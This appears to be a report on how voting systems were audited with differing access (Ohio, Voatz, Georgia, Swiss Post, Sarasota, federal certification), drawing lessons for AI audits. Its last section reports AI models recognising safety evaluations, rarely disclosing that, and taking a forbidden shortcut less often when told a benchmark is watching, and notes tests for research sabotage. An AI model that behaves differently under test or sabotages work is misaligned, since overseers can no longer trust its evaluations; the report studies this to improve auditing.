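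The methods also differed. MicroSolved worked through its phases in order and compared the systems with a list of good practices. Aviv and colleagues followed no particular method and moved from one likely weak spot to the next, as an attacker would. They admit that this approach depends heavily on the reviewers' skill and luck, and that finding nothing would have proved little. Even with the same code, MicroSolved might have missed the attack that spreads through a county.

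The teams' budgets are hard to compare. GantNews reported that MicroSolved and SysTest Labs, the test laboratory that handled other parts of the study, won contracts worth $1.8 million. The universities were subcontractors to SysTest. That total doesn't show how much money each team had for its security tests.

In a better experiment, one team would test a system first without the source code and then with it. Ohio did not do this. McDaniel and colleagues believed that someone with only limited access to the equipment could have found most of the problems in their report. If they are right, source code mainly saves time. But reviewers have a deadline that an attacker may not have, so the time saved can determine whether a flaw gets into the report.

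### Voatz: the app first, then the source code

Voatz is a smartphone voting app that several American states and cities tried out for overseas voters and others who had difficulty getting to the polls. It records votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger meant to be hard to alter. In *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain* (2020), Specter, Koppel and Weitzner of MIT examined the app without the company's help. They downloaded the Android version and reverse engineered it. Attacking the real servers could have been illegal and might have disrupted an election, so they wrote a simple server of their own for the app to connect to.

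"The Ballot Is Busted Before the Blockchain," a security analysis of the Voatz voting app, found that an attacker who controlled a voter's phone could get around the app's malware detection and then see or change the vote. Someone watching the network could sometimes infer the voter's choice from the length of the encrypted messages. An attacker who controlled Voatz's server could also alter votes, because the app had no way to check that the ledger matched the voter's choice.

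Voatz replied that the researchers had used an old version of the app and had merely imagined how its servers worked. The second point was fair, because researchers who have only the app cannot know what checks a company runs on its own servers.

The security company Trail of Bits could settle much of this dispute because it had the source code for both the app and the servers. Voatz and Tusk Philanthropies, a foundation that promotes mobile voting, had hired it to review the system. Its report of March 2020 confirmed the vulnerabilities the MIT researchers had described. It listed 79 findings, a third of them high severity (Biometric Update, *Third party Voatz security assessment says third of findings were high severity*). No one could have seen several of the 79 from the app. For example, Voatz's developers had access to sensitive credentials, and the company could not track the commands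 its administrators issued.

Biometric Update also describes an earlier inspection with plenty of inside access. In September 2019, HIRT, a federal team that hunts for intruders in computer networks, examined 14 servers and 21 workstations at Voatz and monitored network traffic at the company's headquarters. It found no sign of an intruder and praised the company's precautions. This doesn't contradict the MIT paper, because HIRT was checking for break-ins to the company's network, while the MIT researchers wanted to know whether someone could change a vote.

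Pro V&V's *VOATZ Final Test Report Revision 02* (2020) describes another kind of examination, in which the test laboratory evaluated the system against the 2015 federal guidelines and Voatz's own stated requirements. The laboratory checked whether voters could install the app, register, receive a ballot and vote, and whether the system met the requirements for accessibility, security and privacy. Four groups had now examined Voatz within a year, and each could answer only the question that its access and instructions allowed.

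The MIT researchers could study Voatz's app independently because the company had to put it on voters' phones. Outsiders can't do the same with a closed-weight AI model because they have no copy of it.

### Georgia: testing a machine and reviewing the claims

Georgia's voters make their choices on the ImageCast X, a Dominion touchscreen that prints a paper ballot for a separate scanner to count. During a lawsuit over the state's voting system, a court allowed the plaintiffs' experts to examine one. J. Alex Halderman and Drew Springall described the results in *Security Analysis of Georgia's ImageCast X Ballot Marking Devices* (2021). They had the equipment but not the source code.

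Their most serious finding was a flaw in how the machine handled the files that a county copies to it before each election. The machine did not properly check where it was putting a file's contents, so a specially made file could place an attacker's program on it. Someone who had broken into the county's election management system could therefore infect every ImageCast X in the county without touching any of them. In June 2022, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an advisory that listed nine vulnerabilities in the machine and recommended precautions. CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election.

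Dominion's lawyers then hired MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) judged that the attacks Halderman and Springall had proposed were infeasible in a real election. In its view, five of the six could affect only a small number of votes on one device at a time. The sixth could spread, but the attacker would first need access to Dominion's software and hardware, which election officials were supposed to control.

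Halderman objected that MITRE had reached this conclusion without access to the equipment or the software. He also considered MITRE's main assumption false, because outsiders already had Georgia's election software. People working for allies of Donald Trump had copied it at an office in Coffee County in January 2021.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. A person with a machine can show that an attack works on it, but not how well thousands of polling places guard their equipment. A reviewer who relies on written procedures does not learn whether officials follow them. The events in Coffee County made MITRE's assumption hard to defend in Georgia, and MITRE's client had an obvious interest in the answer. Even so, a state deciding how urgently to replace its software needs both kinds of information.

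### Swiss Post: the same code, but more readers

In Switzerland, letting more people read the code exposed a flaw in an Internet voting system that appointed experts had examined and approved. Swiss Post planned to offer the system, which the Spanish company Scytl had built. In February 2019 Swiss Post opened the source code to outside researchers, and within weeks Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague had found a way to defeat one of the system's central safeguards. Their paper, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019), explains the method.

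The system shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Each server that does the shuffling must also publish a mathematical proof that it has not replaced any votes. The proof depends on commitments, which work rather like sealed envelopes. The server commits to a number *m* without revealing it, and must not be able to change it later. In its simplest form, the commitment is

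*C* = *g*ᵐ · *h*ʳ

where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers and *r* is a random number that hides *m*. All the arithmetic takes place in a system where it is practically impossible to work backwards from *h* to find an *x* such that *h* = *g*ˣ. But if someone knows *x* from the start, they can rewrite the commitment as *C* = *g*ᵐ⁺ˣʳ and open it as a different number *m*′ by choosing

*r*′ = *r* + (*m* − *m*′) / *x*

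Suppose that *x* is 2, *m* is 5 and *r* is 3. The exponent is 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. The server can later claim that *m* was 7 and *r* was 2 without the change showing, because 7 + 2 × 2 is also 11.

Scytl's code let a server generate the public numbers without proving that it had not kept the equivalent of *x*. Someone who controlled that server could have replaced votes and still produced a proof that passed every check. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this, because the system worked correctly as long as the server followed the protocol. A reader needed the code to find the flaw, and had to know what the mathematics required.

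The researchers soon published further flaws, one of which affected the system that four cantons were already using. Swiss Post withdrew that system before the votes in May 2019. It said that the problem with the shuffle had come to light in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Too few people had seen the code, and nobody had made sure that Scytl fixed a flaw that at least one person had noticed. Opening the code exposed both failures and brought in specialists whom the authorities had not chosen.

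### Time, tools and confidential reports

Even an official promise of full access can leave out a good deal. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's page for the *EVEREST Report* (2017) says that Ohio's university teams received source code, software and equipment for most of the systems in the state. According to McDaniel and colleagues, the review should have started in early September, but the code arrived on 1 October, a usable set of machines followed around 10 October, and more equipment kept coming until early November. By 19 November the teams had done the vast majority of their work. Butler and colleagues say that contract negotiations and legal issues took an enormous amount of time at the start.

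Important pieces of the code were missing, including some of the programs that start the machines and some libraries that the vendors had bought from other companies. The vendors said their licences did not allow them to share the libraries. The teams could only watch how the missing parts behaved, which McDaniel and colleagues considered a very limited way to check them. Hart and Premier had also promised software updates but did not deliver them in time for the review.

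At first the teams also lacked the tools that turn source code into a working program, some of which came from companies that had gone out of business years before. Premier supplied a computer with the full set on 16 November, when the Penn State team was already starting to write its report. ES&S and Hart never supplied one. Without the tools, the reviewers could not change a few lines and run the program again, which is one of the main advantages of having source code. Nor could they confirm that the code they were reading was the code on the machines.

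The gaps also limited what the reviewers could test on the machines. The Penn State researchers had little of the source code for Premier's electronic poll book and no copy of the software to restore. They confirmed that the device would accept a replacement operating system from a memory card, but stopped before the installation finished because it might have ruined the device, so they could not tell whether the new system would replace the old one permanently or run only until someone switched the device off.

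Earlier reviewers' public reports described many flaws only in general terms and left the details to confidential appendices. After weeks of negotiation, Premier let the Penn State team read the California and Florida appendices on 19 November. The researchers had to go to Harrisburg, read them under a lawyer's supervision and accept restrictions on taking notes. Hart did not provide any appendices. The team therefore spent many hours searching dozens of files for details that earlier reviewers had already written down. Butler and colleagues recommend that future reviewers get such reports at the start, under a confidentiality agreement, so they can spend their time on parts that nobody has examined.

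The vendors' training sessions were more useful because they showed the researchers how Ohio's counties used the equipment, which is hard to learn from code.

### Florida: how scope limits a finding of no cause

A reviewer with good access to one part of a system may still be unable to answer the question people care about. In November 2006, about 18,000 voters in Sarasota County, Florida, cast ballots on ES&S touchscreen machines with no recorded choice for Congress. That number was far higher than usual, and the winner's margin was only 369 votes. The state asked a group of computer scientists to find out whether the software was responsible.

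Yasinsac, Wagner and colleagues read the source code of the machine's firmware and concluded unanimously that it had not caused or contributed to the missing votes (*Software Review and Security Analysis of the ES&S iVotronic*, 2007). They also found serious security flaws in the firmware. Aviv and colleagues point out that the review covered only version 8.0.1.2 of the firmware and none of ES&S's other software or hardware.

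In *Stones Unturned* (2007), David Dill and Dan Wallach argued that the investigation had left too many possibilities open. Before the election, the vendor had warned Florida's counties that some screens were slow to respond to a touch. Finding out whether this mattered would require testing the actual machines with people pressing the screens. Source code shows what the program should do with a touch, but a worn or badly adjusted screen may not send the right signal. Dill and Wallach also wanted a more thorough examination of the machines Sarasota's voters had used. Wallach was not neutral, since he had testified for the losing candidate, but anyone could check the questions he and Dill raised.

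The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, later did some of this work. In *Results of GAO's Testing of Voting Systems Used in Sarasota County* (2008), it reported that the firmware on 115 machines matched the certified version. It also cast test ballots in 112 ways and deliberately misadjusted two machines to see whether they would still record votes correctly. None of these tests suggested that the machines had caused the missing votes. Many researchers now blame the ballot's layout, which made the congressional race easy to overlook.

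The first team's conclusion therefore seems to have been right, but its evidence covered only the firmware. Dill and Wallach were justified in asking for more evidence, even though the additional tests found nothing. When reviewers report that they found no cause, their finding covers only what they examined, but newspapers and courts tend to repeat it without mentioning that limit.

### Which flaws needed which access

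The table lists the least access anyone had when they found each kind of flaw in these cases. A better tester might have managed with less, and one team could easily miss a flaw that another found without source code. The first row refers to a flaw in Dominion scanners that researchers later discovered from published election data alone.

| Kind of flaw | Least access that was enough | What further access added or could add |
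|---|---|---|
| Votes that outsiders can put back in the order voters cast them | Published election data | The code can show the cause |
| Default passwords, missing updates, poor locks | Working equipment | Little |
| Predictable voter codes (Hart) | About 25 codes | The code confirms the formula |
| Buttons and switches that lose votes (ES&S scanner) | A working machine and someone to try them | Ohio's code reviewers did not list these flaws |
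| Votes lost because of altered files (Premier) | Equipment and fuzzing | The code can explain which changes work, and why |
| Errors that let an attacker run a program | Equipment and reverse engineering or fuzzing (Premier, Georgia) | The code makes them quicker to find and easier to confirm |
| Undocumented cartridge that bypasses passwords (ES&S) | Source code and a machine | Manuals and training did not mention it |
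| Attack that spreads from one voter's machine to a whole county (ES&S) | Source code and equipment for the whole system | Nobody in Ohio demonstrated it with less |
| Poor control over a company's own staff (Voatz) | Source code and information from inside the company | The app alone could not reveal it |
| Proof of honest counting that an insider can forge (Swiss Post) | Source code and specialist knowledge | More readers made discovery more likely |
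| Screens that respond badly to touch | The machines that voters used | Source code cannot rule it out |

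## Why certified voting systems still had serious flaws

Vendors gave the test laboratories that approved these systems working machines, manuals and source code, which was more access than MicroSolved had in Ohio. Yet outside reviewers found dozens of flaws in the same systems within weeks. The flaws remained mostly because of how the laboratories tested and what happened to their results.

Much of the evidence comes from two congressional hearings, published as *Voting Machines* (House Committee on House Administration and House Committee on Science, 2006) and *Certification and Testing of Electronic Voting Systems* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2007). David Wagner, a Berkeley computer scientist who also helped review the ES&S firmware in Florida, testified at both. In 2006 he counted at least eight security studies of commercial voting systems in the previous five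 years, and said that every one had found new flaws in systems the laboratories had approved.

### From the vendor to the approved list

Before 2007, a vendor chose a laboratory, agreed to pay it, and then handed over the equipment, the documents and its own source code. The vendor did not have to supply the code for commercial off-the-shelf products such as Windows. Mark Skall, who ran the software testing division at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explained in 2007 that companies like Microsoft would not release it. The laboratories could see how these products behaved but could not read their code, so some flaws got through at this first step.

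The laboratory then tested the system against the federal standard, which for most equipment in use in 2006 was the 1990 or 2002 version. The standard listed requirements and described the tests to run. According to Wagner, the laboratories ran only those tests, and many requirements had no test. A system could therefore violate a requirement and still pass every test.

If a system failed, the laboratory told the vendor, which made changes and resubmitted it. Mac Slingerlend, chief executive of the laboratory Ciber, said this could happen 50 times. Nobody else learned what had failed or what the vendor had changed. A laboratory did not have to report a serious flaw it noticed if the flaw broke no specific requirement.

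The vendor owned the final report, and the association of state election directors relied on it to decide whether to add the system to its approved list. The association's members did this work unpaid and without federal money. Douglas Kellner, co-chair of New York's State Board of Elections, once asked them how a system that did not meet the standard had been approved. They replied that Ciber had recommended it and that nothing in Ciber's report suggested a problem.

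States and counties then bought the system because it was on the list. Linda Lamone, who ran Maryland's elections, told the 2006 hearing that buyers based their decisions on whether a system met the federal guidelines, not on whether the guidelines were comprehensive enough. Approval meant only that a laboratory had reported no unresolved failure in the tests it ran, but many buyers treated it as evidence that the machine was secure.

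### Tests of what a machine should do

Wagner thought the tests themselves were too narrow. They mostly checked functions, such as whether a machine displayed the ballot and added up the votes. A tester can check a function by using it, but security depends on the machine never doing certain things, and testing that takes a red team. For example, a laboratory could confirm that a poll worker's cartridge opened the ES&S touchscreen machine without learning what a voter could do with a magnet and a handheld computer.

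Reliability tests had a similar weakness. In 2005, California ran a large test of one federally approved system under conditions meant to resemble a real election. The results suggested that about 20 percent of the machines would have failed at least once on election day. A laboratory testing only a few machines could easily miss this. If each machine has a 20 percent chance of failing during the day, three machines have a 0.8³, or about 51 percent, chance of all getting through it.

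Certification tests could have been more demanding without involving a skilled attacker. In 2002, approved software in Broward County, Florida, at first miscounted thousands of votes because it could not handle more than about 32,000. That limit suggests a common programming mistake, storing a total in sixteen binary digits with one reserved for the sign. The highest total that fits is 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, and the next vote makes it negative. Running 33,000 test votes through the software would probably have revealed the problem.

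### Rules that the laboratories did not enforce

Some flaws got through certification even though the standard clearly prohibited them. The best example is Diebold's use of interpreted code, which another program, the interpreter, carries out step by step while the machine is running. Diebold's voting machine printed reports by running small programs stored on its memory card and written in the company's own interpreted language, AccuBasic. Someone who could write to the card could therefore change part of what the machine did after the laboratory had tested it.

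The federal standards had banned interpreted code since 1990. John Washburn, a software tester who represented the campaign group VoteTrustUSA at the 2007 hearing, believed that the laboratories had still passed 11 systems containing it over about four years. He also submitted a film of a mock election in which someone changed the outcome even though the election official had followed every procedure. Washburn said this was possible only because the system violated the standard.

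California's Secretary of State asked Wagner, David Jefferson and Matt Bishop to examine Diebold's interpreter. Their *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (2006), reprinted in the record of the 2006 hearing, reported several security flaws in code that the laboratories had approved. Outside experts had found one of these flaws in 1997 and again in 2003, but no laboratory flagged it in the nine years after 1997.

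This is strong evidence that the laboratories hadn't just been unlucky. Experts working separately had found the same flaw three times, so it can't have been very hard to find. The ban on interpreted code was also easy to apply, since anyone who reads an interpreter's source code can tell what it is.

Other requirements were too vague to enforce. The 2002 standard required vendors to "deploy protection against the many forms of threats" that a system might face. Wagner thought the flaws researchers had found violated this requirement, but a laboratory would have had trouble turning it into a clear pass-or-fail test.

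New York discovered another unenforced rule by accident when ES&S asked the state to exempt it from a source code requirement in the 2005 standard. The company argued that its system had been approved under the 2002 standard even though that standard contained the same requirement. Kellner concluded that Ciber had never tested for the requirement and had not mentioned the omission in its report. Slingerlend told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that he believed Ciber had tested everything in the 2002 standard. His colleague could not say whether that included the source code requirement, and promised to check.

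Washburn also questioned whether approval applied to the software that counties ran. ES&S built the details of each election into its scanner software, so the program changed with each election. Sequoia's county software came with tools to change some of its own instructions, so the version in use on election night could differ from the one the laboratory had received. Even a perfect test would not have covered these changes.

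### Ciber and SysTest

Ciber had tested the software in an estimated 70 percent of the voting machines used in November 2006. Nobody knew the exact figure, because there was no public record of which laboratory had tested which system. This testing made up about a quarter of one percent of Ciber's business. Slingerlend said that one employee in Huntsville, Alabama, had been responsible for it for about ten years.

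In the summer of 2006, the EAC sent an assessor to examine the laboratories that had been testing for the state election directors. The assessor wrote that Ciber "has not shown the resources to provide a reliable product". Ciber's reports described its tests briefly or not at all, so a reader could not tell whether it had finished them. An independent reviewer working for New York similarly found that Ciber's test plans for that state did not describe its methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests.

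Slingerlend accepted much of this. He said the employee in Huntsville knew the systems and vendors well but, like a cook without recipes, did not write down what he did. Slingerlend thought the testing was sound despite the poor records, but nobody could check that without the records. The outside reviews had also found flaws in systems that Ciber had passed, which gave good reason to doubt its testing too.

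The EAC did not promptly warn the states. The July 2006 assessment became public only in January 2007, after the congressional elections. New York suspended Ciber that month. At the hearing in May, Representative Carolyn Maloney asked why the EAC had not shared such information with election officials. Donetta Davidson, the EAC's chair, replied that it would do so now that it had started certifying systems itself. She also said that the EAC needed to make sure reports were reliable before passing them on, but reliability should have been less of a concern with this report because it came from the EAC's own assessor.

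SysTest was one of the first two laboratories to receive full federal accreditation, in early 2007. In October 2008, shortly before the presidential election, the EAC suspended it after NIST's accreditation programme had. Inspectors had found inadequately validated test methods and staff without proper training. SysTest later regained its accreditation. Its suspension shows that a laboratory could pass the new entry checks and still do poor work. But the inspectors noticed within two years, whereas Ciber had worked under the old arrangements for about a decade before anyone stopped it.

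### Who paid, and who could see the results

Wagner told both hearings that the laboratories had a conflict of interest because vendors paid them. A laboratory that failed many products might lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Lawrence Norden, who had led a Brennan Center for Justice study of voting security, made the same point. Davidson also called the arrangement a conflict, and wanted Congress to let the EAC collect the vendors' fees and assign the laboratories, perhaps by lot. Slingerlend said that Ciber would not object to this.

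Nobody at the hearings produced a case in which a laboratory had knowingly passed a bad system to please a vendor, so the evidence that vendor payment caused the flaws is weaker than the evidence that unenforced rules did. Payment may have mattered in a less obvious way, because vendors wanted quick approval and had little reason to complain about easy tests or thin reports. States and voters would have complained, but they were not Ciber's customers.

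They also could not see the reports. When one state's Secretary of State asked a laboratory whether it had approved a certain system, the laboratory refused to answer because it discussed its tests only with the manufacturer. New York paid Ciber for a report on which off-the-shelf products could skip source code testing. The state's technical experts had carefully negotiated the report with Ciber, but Ciber insisted on marking it confidential. When Kellner protested, a Ciber lawyer rewrote the report and offered him that version for publication. The state eventually released the original after a formal procedure.

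Slingerlend gave two reasons for secrecy. Ciber did not want competitors to copy its methods, and early results could mislead people because the vendor might still be correcting faults. The second reason is a fair argument for withholding results until a test is over. Slingerlend agreed that the final results could be public.

Secrecy probably made the other problems last longer. If outsiders could have read Ciber's reports, some would surely have asked why the security tests were missing. But publication alone would not have been enough, because readers can check little in a report that hardly describes its tests.

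### Failures in elections did not affect approval

The counting problem in Broward County came back in 2004 and affected the result of a state proposition. Orange County had it too. Election staff had discovered it two years earlier, but no rule required anyone to report such failures, and nobody had the job of investigating them and changing the standard. Wagner contrasted this with aviation, where airlines must report failures and near-failures, independent investigators study them, and the regulator revises its rules.

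There was also no procedure for withdrawing approval if a serious flaw came to light later. The EAC said it could decertify only systems it had certified, and in May 2007 it had not yet certified any. The state election directors, who had approved every system in use, did not investigate either. Wagner called the issue a political "hot potato". Counties would be in serious trouble just before an election if someone ruled that their system had never met the standard.

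Officials who looked for flaws on their own could suffer for it. A Florida county official let outside experts test his equipment and announced that they had found security defects. All three vendors certified in Florida then refused to do business with his county until the state intervened. In Utah, an official who had invited a similar test came under pressure to resign.

The EAC's first system for reporting problems, introduced in 2007, also had gaps. It accepted reports only from election officials, and only about EAC-certified equipment that a county had used in a federal election. It also excluded failures that someone could blame on procedures. Washburn mentioned Pottawattamie County, Iowa, where a programming error caused the system to miscount a primary in June 2006. This did not count as an "anomaly" under the new definition, because the county should have caught the error in its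 own tests before the election. Norden added that officials could not report anonymously, although they depended on the vendors for technical help.

### What the laboratories and officials said in their defence

The laboratories' best argument was that they had tested what the standard required. Slingerlend insisted that Ciber had done its job under the 2002 standard, but conceded that the standard may not have been good enough. Skall partly supported him, saying that thorough testing was very difficult without precise requirements and that no amount of testing could prove software secure. He also noted that each laboratory still wrote its own tests because no common set existed.

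This is a good defence for vague rules such as the one about "many forms of threats", but not for interpreted code, which the standard banned outright, or for tests that Ciber could not show it had carried out.

Slingerlend also complained that the EAC kept changing what it wanted. He said Ciber had prepared for the 2002 standard when the EAC asked it to meet the 2005 one, which the EAC had not required of the laboratories accredited the previous summer. Ciber sent its latest answers on 26 February 2007 and had heard nothing by early May. The EAC was short of staff. Norden said it had fewer than 30 employees and a budget of $15 million in 2006. But these points concern Ciber's accreditation and do not explain how it had tested systems in earlier years.

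Davidson's defence was that attacking a real election requires knowledge of the system and access to it, and that good storage, trained staff and audits can prevent or reveal an attack. The only successful attack she knew of was in a laboratory at Princeton. Maloney replied that officials might not know about an attack on election day, since nobody had tested the machines against hackers. Both had a point, because the hearings produced no evidence that anyone had hacked an election, but 15 states had no consistent paper record that could have shown it.

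Lamone asked for patience, comparing better voting standards to clean-air laws, which often give industry ten years to comply. Maryland expected to keep its machines for fifteen years, so a new standard could improve elections only gradually, and change has been as slow as she expected.

### The federal programme today

In May 2007, Skall expected to deliver a comprehensive new standard within two months and thought it would last for many years. But the EAC adopted the current standard, VVSG 2.0, on 10 February 2021, according to its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). VVSG 2.0 requires software independence, which Skall's committee had already recommended in 2006. This means that an undetected software error must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the election result. In practice, this usually requires paper records that officials can check by hand.

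The first system certified to the standard was Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0, which the EAC (2025) announced more than four years after adopting it. By October 2026, the EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* listed four systems under VVSG 2.0, from three manufacturers:

| System | Manufacturer | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Verity Vanguard 1.0 | Hart InterCivic | 7 July 2025 |
| VSR1 2.1 | Smartmatic | 26 November 2025 |
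| Verity Vanguard 1.1 | Hart InterCivic | 26 June 2026 |
| VxSuite 4.0 | VotingWorks | announced 28 September 2026 |

Few voters have used systems certified to the new standard, VVSG 2.0. Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard®* lists five counties and one city in Virginia that planned to use Vanguard for the first time in November 2026. ES&S had no system certified to the new standard by then. The EAC had approved the test plan for its EVS 7.0.0.0, but testing was unfinished in September. Equipment certified to the older standards keeps its certification, and the EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* shows that one company, Clear Ballot, was still applying under the 2005 standard in 2026.

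The programme has changed most in how the laboratories test. The EAC's *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) includes source code review, vulnerability testing and penetration testing among the core tests, which an accredited laboratory must normally carry out itself. According to EAC slides (2026), the defence authorisation act for 2026 also makes penetration testing a legal requirement. These requirements address Wagner's main criticism, at least on paper. Their effect depends on the testers' skill and the time they get.

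The EAC also checks more of the laboratories' work. According to its *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026), the EAC reviewed the test plan, test cases, test records and the report itself before accepting the report on VotingWorks' system. Ciber would have been unlikely to pass such a review with a report that did not describe its tests. Laboratories must also base their test cases on detailed statements published by the EAC, which makes requirements harder to overlook.

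Test reports are now public, including SLI Compliance's *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (2026), and the EAC announces on its website when a vendor abandons a test. A report must list every failure and what the vendor did about it. The laboratory must leave out its proprietary test cases, though, so outsiders can see which tests it ran but may not be able to repeat them.

The way laboratories are paid has barely changed. The EAC's *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Testing Application Package* (2025), a letter about the same system, says VotingWorks "selected" SLI Compliance. The 2026 manual states that a contract with a manufacturer for certification testing is not a prohibited conflict of interest, although the EAC's chair called this arrangement a conflict in 2007. But the manual bars a laboratory from owning shares in the vendor, helping to develop the product it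 tests or accepting a fee that depends on the result, and it bars a vendor from switching laboratories during a test.

A vendor can still choose a different laboratory for its next product. ES&S has named Pro V&V for two versions of its new system and SLI Compliance for a third. There is no sign that it did so to get an easier test, but the laboratories know they are competing for its business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. AI companies create the same incentive when they hire their own auditors.

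The EAC now has better ways to learn about failures. The changes that accompany the 2026 manual require manufacturers to report an anomaly within two days, instead of 15, and to tell the EAC which states and counties receive their systems. A new section explains how the EAC handles reports of vulnerabilities. The EAC's *System End-of-Life Status* (2026) also mentions field reviews and inspections of manufacturers' sites. The EAC can withdraw a system's certification. A separate policy in the EAC's *NOC 26-01* (2026) removes systems that no county uses and no manufacturer supports, but this is only an administrative step.

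### Flaws found since the reforms

Researchers have continued to find serious flaws in federally certified voting systems. An attacker could infect Georgia's ImageCast X through an election file, and published data from certain Dominion scanners revealed the order in which votes were cast. The certification laboratories had the source code for both products but missed flaws that researchers found without it.

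These cases resemble the earlier ones. Each flaw was in something that worked properly in normal use and failed only when someone examined it as an attacker would. Ballot secrecy was also a long-standing requirement, so the scanner flaw is another example of a rule that the tests did not adequately enforce. But because the systems had been certified to the 2005 standard, these cases provide little evidence about how well the newer tests work.

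Corrections can still take a long time to reach voters. CISA published its advisory on the ImageCast X in June 2022. In October 2026, WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026) reported that the State Election Board had voted, in a split decision, to update the software to "mitigate security patch concerns". Some members also wanted to invite federal agencies to help if the Secretary of State did not comply. The board may also have been thinking of problems outside the advisory. Even so, the dispute shows that a federal agency can publicise a flaw but be unable to make a state install the correction.

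It is too early to know whether laboratories testing to VVSG 2.0 miss fewer flaws. VotingWorks' system offers the best chance to find out, because outside researchers can read its source code without a leak, a court order or a state contract, and compare what they find with the laboratory's public report. VotingWorks (2026) describes the system as the first open-source voting system to win federal certification.

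## Black-box audits: what can be learned from outputs alone

Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products, which they call "valuable but insufficient". Election officials have tested voting machines by their outputs alone for decades and ran into many of the same problems before AI auditors did.

### Testing machines before and during an election

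Before an election, county staff run a logic and accuracy test. They mark a stack of ballots with a known number of votes for each candidate, feed the stack through a scanner and compare its totals with the known ones. On a touchscreen machine, they enter votes from a script. The test is good at catching honest mistakes, such as a ballot definition that gives one candidate's votes to another.

Testing outputs alone does little against software written to cheat. Halderman (2017) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that vote-stealing code can detect a test and cheat only after it ends. The code can use the date on the machine's clock or the number of ballots, since a test usually involves far fewer than a day at a polling place. Halderman compared this to Volkswagen's engine software, which hid its cheating during official emissions tests.

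Software can also be written to cheat only after it receives a secret signal. *Testimony of Dr. Dan S. Wallach* (2004) describes how Ron Harris of Nevada's Gaming Control Board rigged slot machines to pay out after a particular series of bets. Harris hid the program in the device that the board's staff used to check the machines, so the staff installed it when they did their inspections. A voting machine could similarly be programmed to cheat only after someone enters an unusual write-in vote. There are about 209 billion strings of eight letters, so testers would have practically no chance of entering the right one.

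California began parallel testing in 2004 to catch software that works correctly only during ordinary tests. Officials choose a few machines at random shortly before the election and set them aside. On election day, testers enter scripted votes on these machines from the opening of the polls to the close, at about the pace of real voters, while cameras record what they press. The software therefore can't detect the test from the date, the hours or the number of votes.

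Parallel testing still doesn't catch machines that cheat only after receiving a secret signal, and officials can miss other rigged machines if they test only a few. If 5 percent of a state's machines are rigged, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 60 percent of the time. A failed test also comes too late, because people have already voted on the other machines. If those machines are paperless, officials know something is wrong but cannot recover the real votes.

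### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

A system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure may still fail as often as 3 times in 1,000 uses. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot establish that. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

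The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the software behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a million clean results are weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. A tester who notices only half of them has to double the limit, to 6 in 1,000. The calculation covers accidents better than attacks, because an attacker who finds one input that works can use it every time.

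These limits matter when AI testers report that they found nothing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed case of research sabotage in tests of four frontier models. They work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, often before release. How reassuring this result is depends on the number and variety of the tests. For example, a model that showed no sabotage in 300 runs could still sabotage 1 percent of its tasks, and a company that gave it 10,000 tasks a day might have 100 sabotaged ones. Running one scenario 300 times would provide weaker evidence than running 300 different scenarios, because the results would not be independent.

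### Whether AI models recognise tests

A voting machine can detect a test only if someone has programmed it to, but an AI model can learn to do so in training without anyone intending it. Recent models have this ability to a considerable degree. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, a model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

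Auditors cannot rely on a model to mention that it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 percent. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese models could also detect safety tests, and could change their behaviour.

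Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The study took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

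Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the other direction. They work at OpenAI and could compare safety tests with production, the actual use of a model by customers or staff. They looked at how agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations.

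Hsu and Arnesen also tried telling the agents about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but saying what it was meant to measure had a large effect, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. The gap between tests and production was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A model may therefore do badly because it mistakes what the test measures and tries to do well at something else.

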